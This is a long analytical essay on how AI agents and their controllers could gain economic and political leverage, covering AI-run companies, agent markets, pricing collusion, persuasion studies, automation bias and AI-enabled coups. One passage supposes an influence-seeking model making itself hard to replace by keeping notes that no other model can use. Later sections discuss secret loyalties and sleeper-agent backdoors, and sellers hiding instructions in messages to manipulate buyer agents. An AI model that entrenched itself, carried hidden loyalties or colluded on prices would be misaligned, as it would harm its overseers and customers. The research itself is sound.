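Whether the company would survive is disputed. Under a model law that many states have used, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argued that the operating agreement can override this rule, because the model law does not list it among the rules an agreement cannot change. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, rejected this reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019). One difficulty is that the model law defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so it is unclear whose agreement it is once they have all left. No court appears to have settled this, and a legislature could close the gap with a one-sentence amendment. The Ohio bill might already do so if a court decided that the program held a decision-making role.

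Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, warned about the idea in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), his term for legal entities that algorithms control without any human above them. He argued that they would be well suited to crime, since there would be nobody to imprison, and that American states would be slow to act because they compete for company registration fees. Officials might not notice such a company. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from having to report their true owners to the federal government.

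Tax raises a similar problem. Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, argue that software has no legal capacity or tax residence, so the duty to pay must fall on the company or person that benefits from the software. Bayern's company could be taxed like any other, but there would be no owner to pursue if it didn't pay.

A program can control cryptocurrency without legally owning it. The payment network checks that a payment was signed with the wallet's secret key, but not who or what signed it, so a program that has the key can hold and spend money without a bank account. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by the researcher Andy Ayrey. But whoever runs the computer can usually copy the key or switch off the program, and the program could not sue someone who stole the money.

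Conventional finance keeps a person involved. Since 2018, US rules have required banks opening an account for a company to identify a person who controls the company. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, adds a signed record of the user's authorisation to an agent's purchases. Other systems involve people less. The crypto exchange Coinbase's x402 system lets programs pay websites directly. Slashdot reported that in September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that gives agents email, phone, banking and a web browser so that they can run a company. Claudius, by contrast, never had access to a payment interface and had to go through a person for every purchase. Agents are getting more power to spend, but the account owner can still withdraw all the money.

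### Making contracts and hiring people

An AI agent doesn't need legal personality to make a contract on someone else's behalf. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed it. The contract binds the people or companies that use the programs.

Fortune (2026) reported that when a Stockholm café needed a barista, its AI agent advertised the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. In San Francisco, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers. Luna told Sherwood News, "I own and operate Andon Market," but Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay.

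Luna has also dismissed a worker. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and that the agent had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. An agent that can dismiss employees has some leverage over them, as any manager does. How much depends on Andon's staff, who hold the real authority if they examine each dismissal but pass much of it to the agent if they approve its decisions without scrutiny.

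So far, people have stepped in quickly. Claudius once offered an employee $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, to guard its fridge, and dropped the idea when a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire. Another time, a confused vote over the chief executive's name led it to announce that a member of staff had won the job, and the project's overseers took back control. Both mistakes were easy to spot and reverse, but similar ones may not be in a company where an agent handles thousands of contracts.

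### Markets where agents trade with agents

A bad bargain is harder to spot. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which Claude asked 69 Anthropic employees, each given a budget of $100, what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then haggled for them without human involvement and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees exchanged the actual goods, and one man received a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

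Anthropic ran four versions of the market, only one of which counted. In two of them, each person's agent was equally likely to run on Haiku 4.5, a small model, or Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price in the market was $12. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

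The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. Participants rated both models' deals as almost exactly fair. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

Opus did better through skill and had no leverage in the strict sense, since the other side could refuse any deal without losing anything it needed. But the finding bears on dependence, because people who can't tell that their agent is doing badly have little reason to look for another. The participants were volunteers trading small items with colleagues, so the gap may be much larger or smaller in a commercial market.

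Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025) is a larger simulation, in which 100 customer agents and 300 business agents traded in things such as restaurant meals and home improvements. With ideal search results, the best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers. But the models strongly tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as good quality. Sellers could also manipulate some of the models, including by hiding instructions in their messages.

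A business that exploits this tendency benefits from a flaw in its customers' software. If most customers came to use the same agent, leverage over businesses could arise. A restaurant that relied on that agent for bookings would have to adapt to whatever the agent favoured. The agent's supplier could exploit this, for instance by charging restaurants for a better position. If the preference were an accident of training, restaurants would still have to adapt to it, even though nobody had chosen it.

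### Becoming costly to replace

Emerson's rule gives no figure for a supplier's leverage, but a bargaining model can. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two parties would divide the gains from a deal. Let V be the value of a service to the buyer, b the value of the buyer's outside option, s what the supplier could earn elsewhere and p the price. The buyer gains V − p − b from the deal and the supplier gains p − s. Nash's solution is the price that makes the product of these gains as large as possible:

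maximise (V − p − b)(p − s)

The two gains have a fixed total, V − b − s, so their product is largest when they are equal. This gives p = (V − b + s)/2. If the supplier has no outside option, s is zero and the price is half the difference between the value of the service and the buyer's alternative:

p = (V − b)/2

Suppose the drafting system is worth 100 a year to the benefits agency after running costs. At first the agency could get 85 from either a rival supplier or its own trained staff. If the 15 gained by using the system is split equally, the supplier gets (100 − 85)/2 = 7.5. A few years later the rivals have left the market, the trained staff have gone, and the best alternative is worth 20. The supplier now gets (100 − 20)/2 = 40, although its drafts are no better than before.

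The agency keeps 60 a year instead of 92.5, so it would have been worth paying up to 32.5 a year to preserve the alternative, even if the agency never used it. A finance ministry would be hard to persuade, because it would see this as paying for idle staff.

The numbers depend on how the bargaining works. In some models the parties take turns making offers, and an outside option matters only if it is better than what a party would get by staying. An agency with an alternative worth 85 would then insist on 85 and leave the supplier 15. If the alternative were worth only 20, the agency's threat to leave would not be credible, and two equally patient parties would get 50 each. *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared this prediction with Nash's in a laboratory and found that it fitted the subjects' behaviour better. Nash's split is more appropriate if the agency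 must rely on its alternative while talks continue, for example because the supplier suspends the service. Under both rules, the supplier's position becomes much stronger when the agency loses its alternatives.

Economists call the expense and effort of changing supplier a switching cost. For the agency, this would include moving its records, testing a new system against past cases and retraining officials while new appeals keep arriving. Paul Klemperer, who developed much of the theory, showed that suppliers may charge very little at first because they can raise the price once customers find it expensive to leave. A cheap first contract is therefore weak evidence that a service will stay cheap. Law can lower some switching costs. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers move to a rival. But an agency that got its data back would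 still have to replace the people who knew how to decide a case. If a few companies dominated the supply of AI, many buyers would also have worse alternatives at the same time.

In this example the vendor collects the 40, and the model's own bargaining position is much weaker. If the vendor has another model that would do the job almost as well, giving 95 instead of 100, the current model's share under the same formula is only 2.5. The agency might not know that the vendor had switched models. An influence-seeking model would therefore have reason to become hard for the vendor, not just the agency, to replace. It could keep case notes that no other model can use, or draft in a style that officials come to insist on. Continued use and wider access would serve it better than money. But to bargain for these, it would have to withhold something, such as good work, and that could prompt the vendor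 to retrain it.

Dependence can also cause harm when nobody is bargaining. At a price of 40, the agency would be better off keeping the service until its value fell below 60, so a system that misread medical forms could destroy up to 40 of the original 100 before leaving made sense. With an alternative worth 85 and a price of 7.5, the agency would leave once the value fell below 92.5.

### Prices that stay high without an agreement

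A buyer's alternatives can get worse if all of a supplier's rivals raise their prices, even when there are many rivals. Suppose another company offers the agency an equally good system for 15, which makes the alternative worth 85. If that company's price rises to 50, the alternative is worth 50, and the first supplier's share under Nash's rule rises from 7.5 to 25. Competition law forbids companies to agree on such increases, but pricing software may produce them without an agreement.

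Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use a standard model to show when this is possible. Two sellers can each earn πᶜ a round by keeping prices high. A seller that undercuts the other earns a larger profit, πᴰ, for one round, after which both charge the competitive price for ever and earn π*. Let δ be the value a seller places on the next round's profit relative to this round's. Keeping the price high pays if

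πᶜ/(1 − δ) ≥ πᴰ + δπ*/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ (πᴰ − πᶜ)/(πᴰ − π*). If the three profits are 10, 15 and 5, then δ must be at least 0.5. Patient sellers can hold a high price without exchanging a word, while impatient ones will undercut each other.

The next experiment tested language-model agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open model. The agents saw their own prices, sales and profits, but had no description of how demand worked. The prompt specified how far ahead they should look.

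| Sellers in the simulated market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

The patient pairs' stated reason was often to avoid a price war. Most differences between sellers weakened the effect, but a difference in model size didn't, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it.

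How a company sets up its pricing agent also affects whether prices stay high. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a tougher market, in which sellers offer identical goods and the cheapest one gets every customer. Agents that chose a new price each round, after reading the full history of their own and their rival's prices, kept prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that read a summary and set a range of prices for the next 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price. These agents also out-earned older, slower pricing programs by undercutting them, which is a sign of competence and is good for buyers. Bichler and colleagues conclude that a regulator can't judge a pricing agent from its model and prompt alone.

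This research began with simpler programs. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues studied Q-learning, a method in which a program learns the value of each action by trial and error. Two programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market and had no way to communicate. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit, their profits typically reached 0.7 to 0.9. When the experimenters forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually returned to high prices. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this behavior.

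Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that language models reach high prices much faster. Their agents did so without any instruction to collude, and the wording of the prompt affected how high the prices went. Keppo and colleagues used a comparable setup, and their results suggest that the risk of collusion is greatest when a few similar agents compete.

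There is less evidence from real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that Assad and colleagues found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose where both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not where only one did. That software predates pricing by language models, which is too recent for comparable field data. Delta Air Lines has announced that generative AI sets some of its domestic fares.

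If language models raise prices in this way outside the laboratory, sellers will gain at their customers' expense even if no system seeks influence. This would be hard to stop under American law, because the main ban on price-fixing requires an agreement, and two programs reacting to each other's prices may not amount to one. The Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, targeted the sharing of information between competitors. Keppo and colleagues say their result on unequal data supports that approach. They also found that a patient agent facing a Q-learning program raised prices by only 2 to 8 per cent. A benefits agency choosing between two bidders might therefore want to know whether the same kind of agent sets both their prices.

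## Political leverage through persuasion, advice and delegated decisions

AI systems can influence which claims a government grants and which laws it enforces by persuading voters, advising officials, or making decisions that officials have delegated to them. Researchers have studied persuasion far more than advice or delegation, although persuasion affects government decisions least directly.

### Persuading voters

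*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. In these, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and those told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. For GPT-4o, one of the models, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

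The models persuaded mainly by supplying information. Tailoring arguments to the person added less than one point, while the number of checkable claims in a conversation was a good predictor of how far opinions moved. But the methods that produced more claims also tended to produce a higher share of wrong ones. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt shifted opinions by 15.9 points, and 29.7 per cent of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in the average condition. The errors seem to be a side effect, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

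A campaign that wants a persuasive chatbot has many possible suppliers, so no single company is likely to gain much leverage over campaigns from its model's persuasive skill alone. The same researchers raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model, by adding a second model that picked the most persuasive of several candidate replies.

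In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested models that argued for candidates in real elections. In the United States, more than 2,300 people talked with a model that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and support for the favoured candidate rose by two or three points on a 100-point scale. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, about four times the measured effect of advertising in 2016 and 2020, according to Science in Poland. Effects in Canada were nearly three times as large as in the United States, but they fell by more than half when the researchers barred the model from citing facts and data.

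Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. Americans were two or three percentage points more likely to choose a candidate if their model had argued for that candidate rather than the opponent. In Canada the difference was eight to ten points. Vargiu and Nai note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) that about a third of the American effect lasted a month. In all the countries, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told both to stick to the facts.

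Newer AI models can be more persuasive than expert humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for them. When the researchers limited an AI system to replies of human length at human speed, it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. A companion paper, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), found that a short conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The approaches that changed opinions the most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, so studies of opinion may not reliably predict what people will do.

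### From a survey to an election

Participants in nearly all these experiments were paid to sit through a political argument. Voters have to come across a message before they can accept it, but most research measures only acceptance, as Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Suppose 2 per cent of voters talk with a persuasive chatbot a month before an election, each becomes 10 percentage points more likely to vote for a candidate, and 40 per cent of that effect lasts until polling day. The candidate gains 0.02 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.08 percentage points, before allowing for anything the opponent does. Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, costs $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by ordinary campaigning, but they found ordinary campaigning much easier to scale.

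In a field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for their own purposes. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 users into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

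The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions in the sample vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with covert persuasion and 21 points with the open conversation. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the argument, but 40 per cent never did, even after the team added economic news and suggested topics to create openings for it.

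The rarity of the argument explains only part of the gap. Among people who did encounter it, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068, still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert mentions were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. Users rated the modified chatbot as more biased and said they were less willing to keep using it.

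The study covered one issue, and the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could train a model to persuade, which might work better. But opinions on a less familiar issue such as basic income should be easier to shift than a vote for president, and most people rarely discuss elections with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when elections or voting came up in 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01 per cent.

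This is good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly swing a national election by rewriting a chatbot's instructions. It is weaker evidence about very close races, because the estimate of 1 point has a margin of error running from −1.6 to 3.7. Cruder attempts are easy to catch. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the press noticed at once. (AI companies can also spend money on campaigns, like any other company.)

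A slant that nobody intended may be harder to notice. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, just before the November 2026 midterm elections, that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. An accidental lean in one popular model pushes all its users the same way, whereas rival campaigns partly cancel each other out. Most users seem to want information rather than a recommendation, according to Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*. The problem remains, because information persuaded people best in the experiments.

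### Advising officials

An official who decides appeals using drafts from an AI system reads every draft as part of the job, while a chatbot company struggles to get voters to read a political argument.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, offer a simple model of how an adviser's influence grows. An official has formal authority over a decision, and learns which option is best with probability E. The adviser learns it with probability e, independently of the official. An official who knows the answer acts on it. One who doesn't know follows an adviser who does. The adviser therefore has real authority when the official is uninformed and the adviser is informed, which happens with probability

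(1 − E)e

Suppose officials at the benefits agency at first have an hour for each appeal and work out the right answer in eight out of ten cases, so E = 0.8. The drafting system is right in nine out of ten, so e = 0.9. Then the caseload grows until officials have a few minutes per case, and E falls to 0.1.

| Chance that the official knows the answer (E) | System's real authority, (1 − E)e | Chance that neither knows |
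|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The system's real authority rises from 0.18 to 0.81, although the system has not improved and the law still gives every decision to the official. The table probably understates the change. In Aghion and Tirole's model an uninformed adviser has nothing to propose, but a drafting system produces a confidently worded draft whether or not it has understood the file. If officials sign whenever they don't know better, the draft determines the outcome in 90 per cent of cases, including the 9 per cent in which neither the official nor the system knows the answer.

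An audit with opposite drafts would also estimate E. If officials who know the answer ignore the draft and the others follow it, Dahl's M equals 1 − E, so the agency's M of 0.8 would mean that officials knew the answer in only one case in five.

Officials partly choose how much to know, and the model explains why good advice makes them check less. Let B be the value to the official of the right decision, and α the probability that the adviser's preferred option is also the best one for the official. Before the cost of studying the file, the official can expect

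EB + (1 − E)eαB

Each unit of extra knowledge is then worth (1 − αe)B. If the adviser is perfectly aligned (α = 1), studying the file is worth 0.5B when the adviser is right half the time, but only 0.1B when it is right nine times in ten. An overworked official who stops reading files after the adviser improves may be making a sensible choice, at least from their own point of view.

The choice is sensible only if α really is close to 1. Aghion and Tirole assume that the two sides' interests overlap enough for an uninformed official to do better by following the adviser than by doing nothing. They also assume the official knows how large the overlap is. Suppose officials believe α is 1, but a slant in the system makes it 0.8. The expected loss is (1 − E)e(1 − α)B, which is 0.036B when E is 0.8 and four and a half times as much, 0.162B, in the busy office where E is 0.1. Officials in the busy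 office are also the least likely to notice the slant. The loss is the same whether the slant came from an influence-seeking model, a vendor or a misread form.

AI may itself be the reason a government office is busy. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al., 2026) argues that public administration has relied on the effort of writing an appeal or complaint to limit how many it receives. A language model removes most of that effort, but agencies are often still legally required to process whatever arrives. After the 2020 election, activists flooded Maricopa County, Arizona, with records requests, apparently without any help from AI, and the county had to divert staff from running elections. An agency can use AI to sort the incoming material, but then the sorting system affects who gets a hearing.

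Aghion and Tirole list urgency, like overload, among the things that raise a subordinate's real authority. In 2025 an engineer working for DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used a language model to pick out contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs that the government could cancel. ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025) reported that the tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts after reading only the opening pages of each. It also wrongly valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million apiece. The department said that its staff reviewed the results, but a reviewer in a hurry is in the position of the uninformed official in Aghion and Tirole's model.

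### How often officials overrule a system

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice even when there is reason to doubt it. Figures from government offices suggest that officials rarely overrule such advice. Police in Spain use a program called VioGén to estimate the danger to women who report violence by a partner. The Eticas Foundation's *External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) found that officers kept its rating in about 95 per cent of cases. In Poland, a program sorted unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get. The Panoptykon Foundation's *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) found that clerks changed fewer than one in a hundred of its results.

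These agreement rates alone can't show that officials had stopped thinking, because an official who checks every file carefully will still usually agree with a system that is nearly always right. It is more useful to compare how often officials follow good advice with how often they follow bad advice.

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made this comparison possible. Staff there who screen reports of child abuse see a risk score, and for a time some of the scores were miscalculated. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. The screeners had other information about the family, such as the call itself, and evidently used it. In the model's terms, E was well above zero.

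Experiments with officials are also less alarming than the Spanish and Polish figures. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave Dutch participants advice that conflicted with other evidence. They told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Across three studies, including one with 1,345 civil servants, people did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert. The civil servants may have been unusually wary, because they took part soon after a national scandal over childcare benefits in which an algorithm had played a part. The comparison also doesn't rule out that officials defer too much to both kinds of adviser.

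Officials sometimes go back to their old habits. Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whom to release before trial, but Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found only a small increase in releases, which faded over time. Judges had their own views of defendants and could ignore the score with little consequence for themselves. By contrast, an official at the benefits agency who rejects a draft has to write a new one while the next case waits.

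Automation bias varies with circumstances, so its overall effect can't be estimated from the number of systems in use alone. Officials resist bad advice when they have their own information and enough time to act on it. Legislators often require human review without providing for that information or time. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the checking that the policies expect of them.

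### Ministers and board members

A few governments and state companies have given an AI system an official title. The best known is Diella, Albania's "minister" for public procurement. The state's information technology agency first built it as a chatbot, using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, gave it ministerial rank and promised that it would free public tenders from corruption.

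People kept the legal right to decide. Under Albania's constitution, only someone eligible for parliament can become a minister, which rules out software. The presidential decree on the new government made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so he or a successor could switch it off.

More than a year later, Diella still seems to be mainly a public face. When Rama presented a new centralised system for government purchasing, he said that technology would support every step but people would still make the decisions (the government's Media and Information Agency, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*). The economy minister described the use of AI in procurement as a goal for the following autumn (Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*). Diella's part in the launch was a video message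 (24 Orë, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). Rama has also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella.

Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella, Albania's AI minister, a smokescreen for the misuse of public money. The agency that built Diella is under investigation for allegedly rigging tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegations are unproven and concern the agency's staff, not the software's behaviour. But if Diella ever chooses between bidders, whoever maintains it could make it favour one of them, and the choice would look impartial.

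Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in October 2025 that an AI system called SKAI would join its board with a vote. The vote's legal force is doubtful because the country's law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons to be directors, though the special legislation governing the fund may make an exception. Even a valid vote would change the result only when the other directors are evenly split, and the state, which owns the fund, can replace the board. SKAI could have more influence through any analysis it gives directors before they vote, which would not require a seat.

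Other appointments are openly advisory. In 2024, the Abu Dhabi conglomerate IHC made an AI system a non-voting board observer. In 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced that an AI system would join its cabinet as an advisory member in January 2026. Where ministers already have capable staff and strong views, E is high and such a system may change very little.

Far more consequential decisions have been delegated to systems with no official title. Between 2013 and 2015, a Michigan system called MiDAS issued fraud findings against unemployed people, in many cases without any human review. The state later checked 22,427 of the fully automated findings and found that 93 per cent were wrong. By then, people had lost tax refunds and wages to penalties they didn't owe. In 2022 the state agreed to a $20 million settlement. As with a fixed credit formula, the influence belonged to those who had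 set the rules, here the agency and its contractors.

### Slow adoption, reasons and courts

Some doubt that governments will soon hand over much authority to AI systems. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that institutions change slowly and that adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Governments have old computer systems, cautious lawyers and long procurement cycles. They must also give reasons for many decisions, and courts can overturn faulty ones.

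The adoption figures give this view some support, though less than they used to. For *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), Britain's National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies in late 2023 and found that 37 per cent had deployed AI, usually for only one or two purposes, while 70 per cent were piloting or planning uses. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and that generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282.

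Both counts predate most of the agents now on sale, so they probably understate current use. They also give a tool that tidies up meeting notes the same weight as one that drafts rulings on benefits. The share of decisions in which an official starts from a machine's draft would be a better measure for this purpose, but few governments seem to publish anything like it. One office can depend heavily on AI even if the government as a whole is slow to adopt it. Nevada, for example, put AI-drafted rulings in front of its appeals staff through a single contract.

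The duty to give reasons used to be a serious obstacle to delegating decisions, because older machine-learning systems produced a score and no explanation. Language models write explanations easily, but the reasons they give may not be the ones that produced the result, and an official who signs them without reading the file can't tell. European law requires more in some cases. In a 2025 judgment on an Austrian credit check, the EU's highest court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that an automated decision actually applied to their data.

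The US Supreme Court's rule in *Morgan v. United States* (1936) that "the one who decides must hear" ought to help, because it requires an official to consider the evidence before ruling on it. But when the same dispute came back five years later, the court held that judges should not normally question officials about how they reached a decision. A claimant who suspects that nobody read the file may therefore have trouble proving it. Records of how long the official had the file open would be useful evidence, if the agency kept them.

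Courts do stop bad systems, but often only after years. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, averaged people's annual income to estimate whether they had received too much in benefits, and sent bills to those it decided had been overpaid. The method was unlawful, but the government did not concede this in court until November 2019, after it had raised debts against more than 400,000 people. Robodebt used a crude formula that any lawyer could examine. A slant in decisions drafted by a language model could be much harder to show, because each refusal would come with plausible reasons and the pattern would appear only across thousands of cases.

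Judicial review also depends on the state's ability to redo the decisions a court sets aside. A court can set aside thousands of refusals at once, but the benefits agency would then have to decide those claims again, and most of the staff who could do so without the system have left.

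## Influence held by the people who control AI systems

A vendor that secretly tunes a benefits agency's model gains influence over some disability claims. The head of a company whose models worked across a government could influence far more decisions, and so could a president or general who could instruct those models. A company head already decides how engineers train a model and who gets to use it. A head of government appoints officials, controls budgets and gives orders with legal force. A military leader commands weapons and, increasingly, the software that runs them. All of them still need other people to carry out most of what they want.

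In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the army's special forces, later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out. Kwak didn't carry out the order, and the lawmakers voted to end martial law within hours.

If an unlawful plan needs the cooperation of 20 officials, and each would independently cooperate with a probability of 0.9, the probability that all of them do is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If obedient software replaces 15 of them, the plan needs only five people and the probability rises to 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. Real officials watch one another, however, so their decisions are not independent. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that officers facing a coup mostly try to end up on the side they expect the others to join.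 A few open refusals, or a few units that obey at once, can therefore determine whether a plot succeeds.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could free a leader from the need for other people's cooperation. It names three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to one leader, secret loyalties in AI systems, and exclusive access to the strongest systems. The paper is about seizing control of a country, but each factor could also give someone who controls AI systems influence well short of that.

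### AI workforces loyal to one leader

A leader with a loyal AI workforce would no longer need soldiers, civil servants or employees who can refuse an instruction, leak it or resign. Staff at AI companies have used this power more than once. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which applied the company's AI to military drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its formal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within five days after more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. They could have taken much of the company's value with them.

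A leader who depends on staff has to keep the support of many of them, but this dependence doesn't guarantee any particular outcome. OpenAI's staff, for example, used their leverage to restore a leader rather than to restrain one. If AI systems did most of the research, a chief executive could dismiss staff who protested.

For this to happen, the systems would have to do these jobs with little help, institutions would have to hand the jobs over, and someone would have to make the systems loyal to a person instead of an office or the law. The military version is some way off because most weapons still need soldiers. A head of government might pursue the civilian version openly, as a way of making officials carry out the programme people voted for. That argument has some merit, since civil servants who ignore an elected government are also a problem. The worry is a system that would not only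 carry out a minister's lawful policy but also help the minister hide spending from parliament or stay in office after losing an election.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. They also want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to ensure that no one person directs enough of it to seize power. These measures would have to be in place before a leader has an AI workforce, because after that the leader could refuse to adopt them.

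### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one party's interests. A human plotter has to recruit people inside the army or the ministries, and any of them may inform on the others. A secretly loyal system would take the place of these recruits, and could work inside an institution whose staff believed they controlled the system.

To make an AI system secretly loyal, a plotter would need to influence its training without colleagues noticing. The loyalty would have to survive later training and testing, and an important institution would have to adopt the system. Company heads are better placed than politicians to influence training unnoticed, though a senior engineer or a foreign intelligence service might also manage it. Davidson and colleagues also worry that once AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, a loyalty could pass from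 one generation to the next.

Laboratory work gives some idea of how hard detection would be. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave models a hidden behaviour and found that standard safety training often failed to remove it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues asked four teams to examine a model that had a concealed aim. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not.

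A government that rents a model is usually in the fourth team's position. It can run many tests, but random tests are a poor way to find a rare disposition. If the disposition shows in one situation in a million, 100,000 randomly chosen tests have only about a 10 per cent chance of finding it (1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰). A contract that lets an independent auditor inspect the model and its training records would help more than a longer test.

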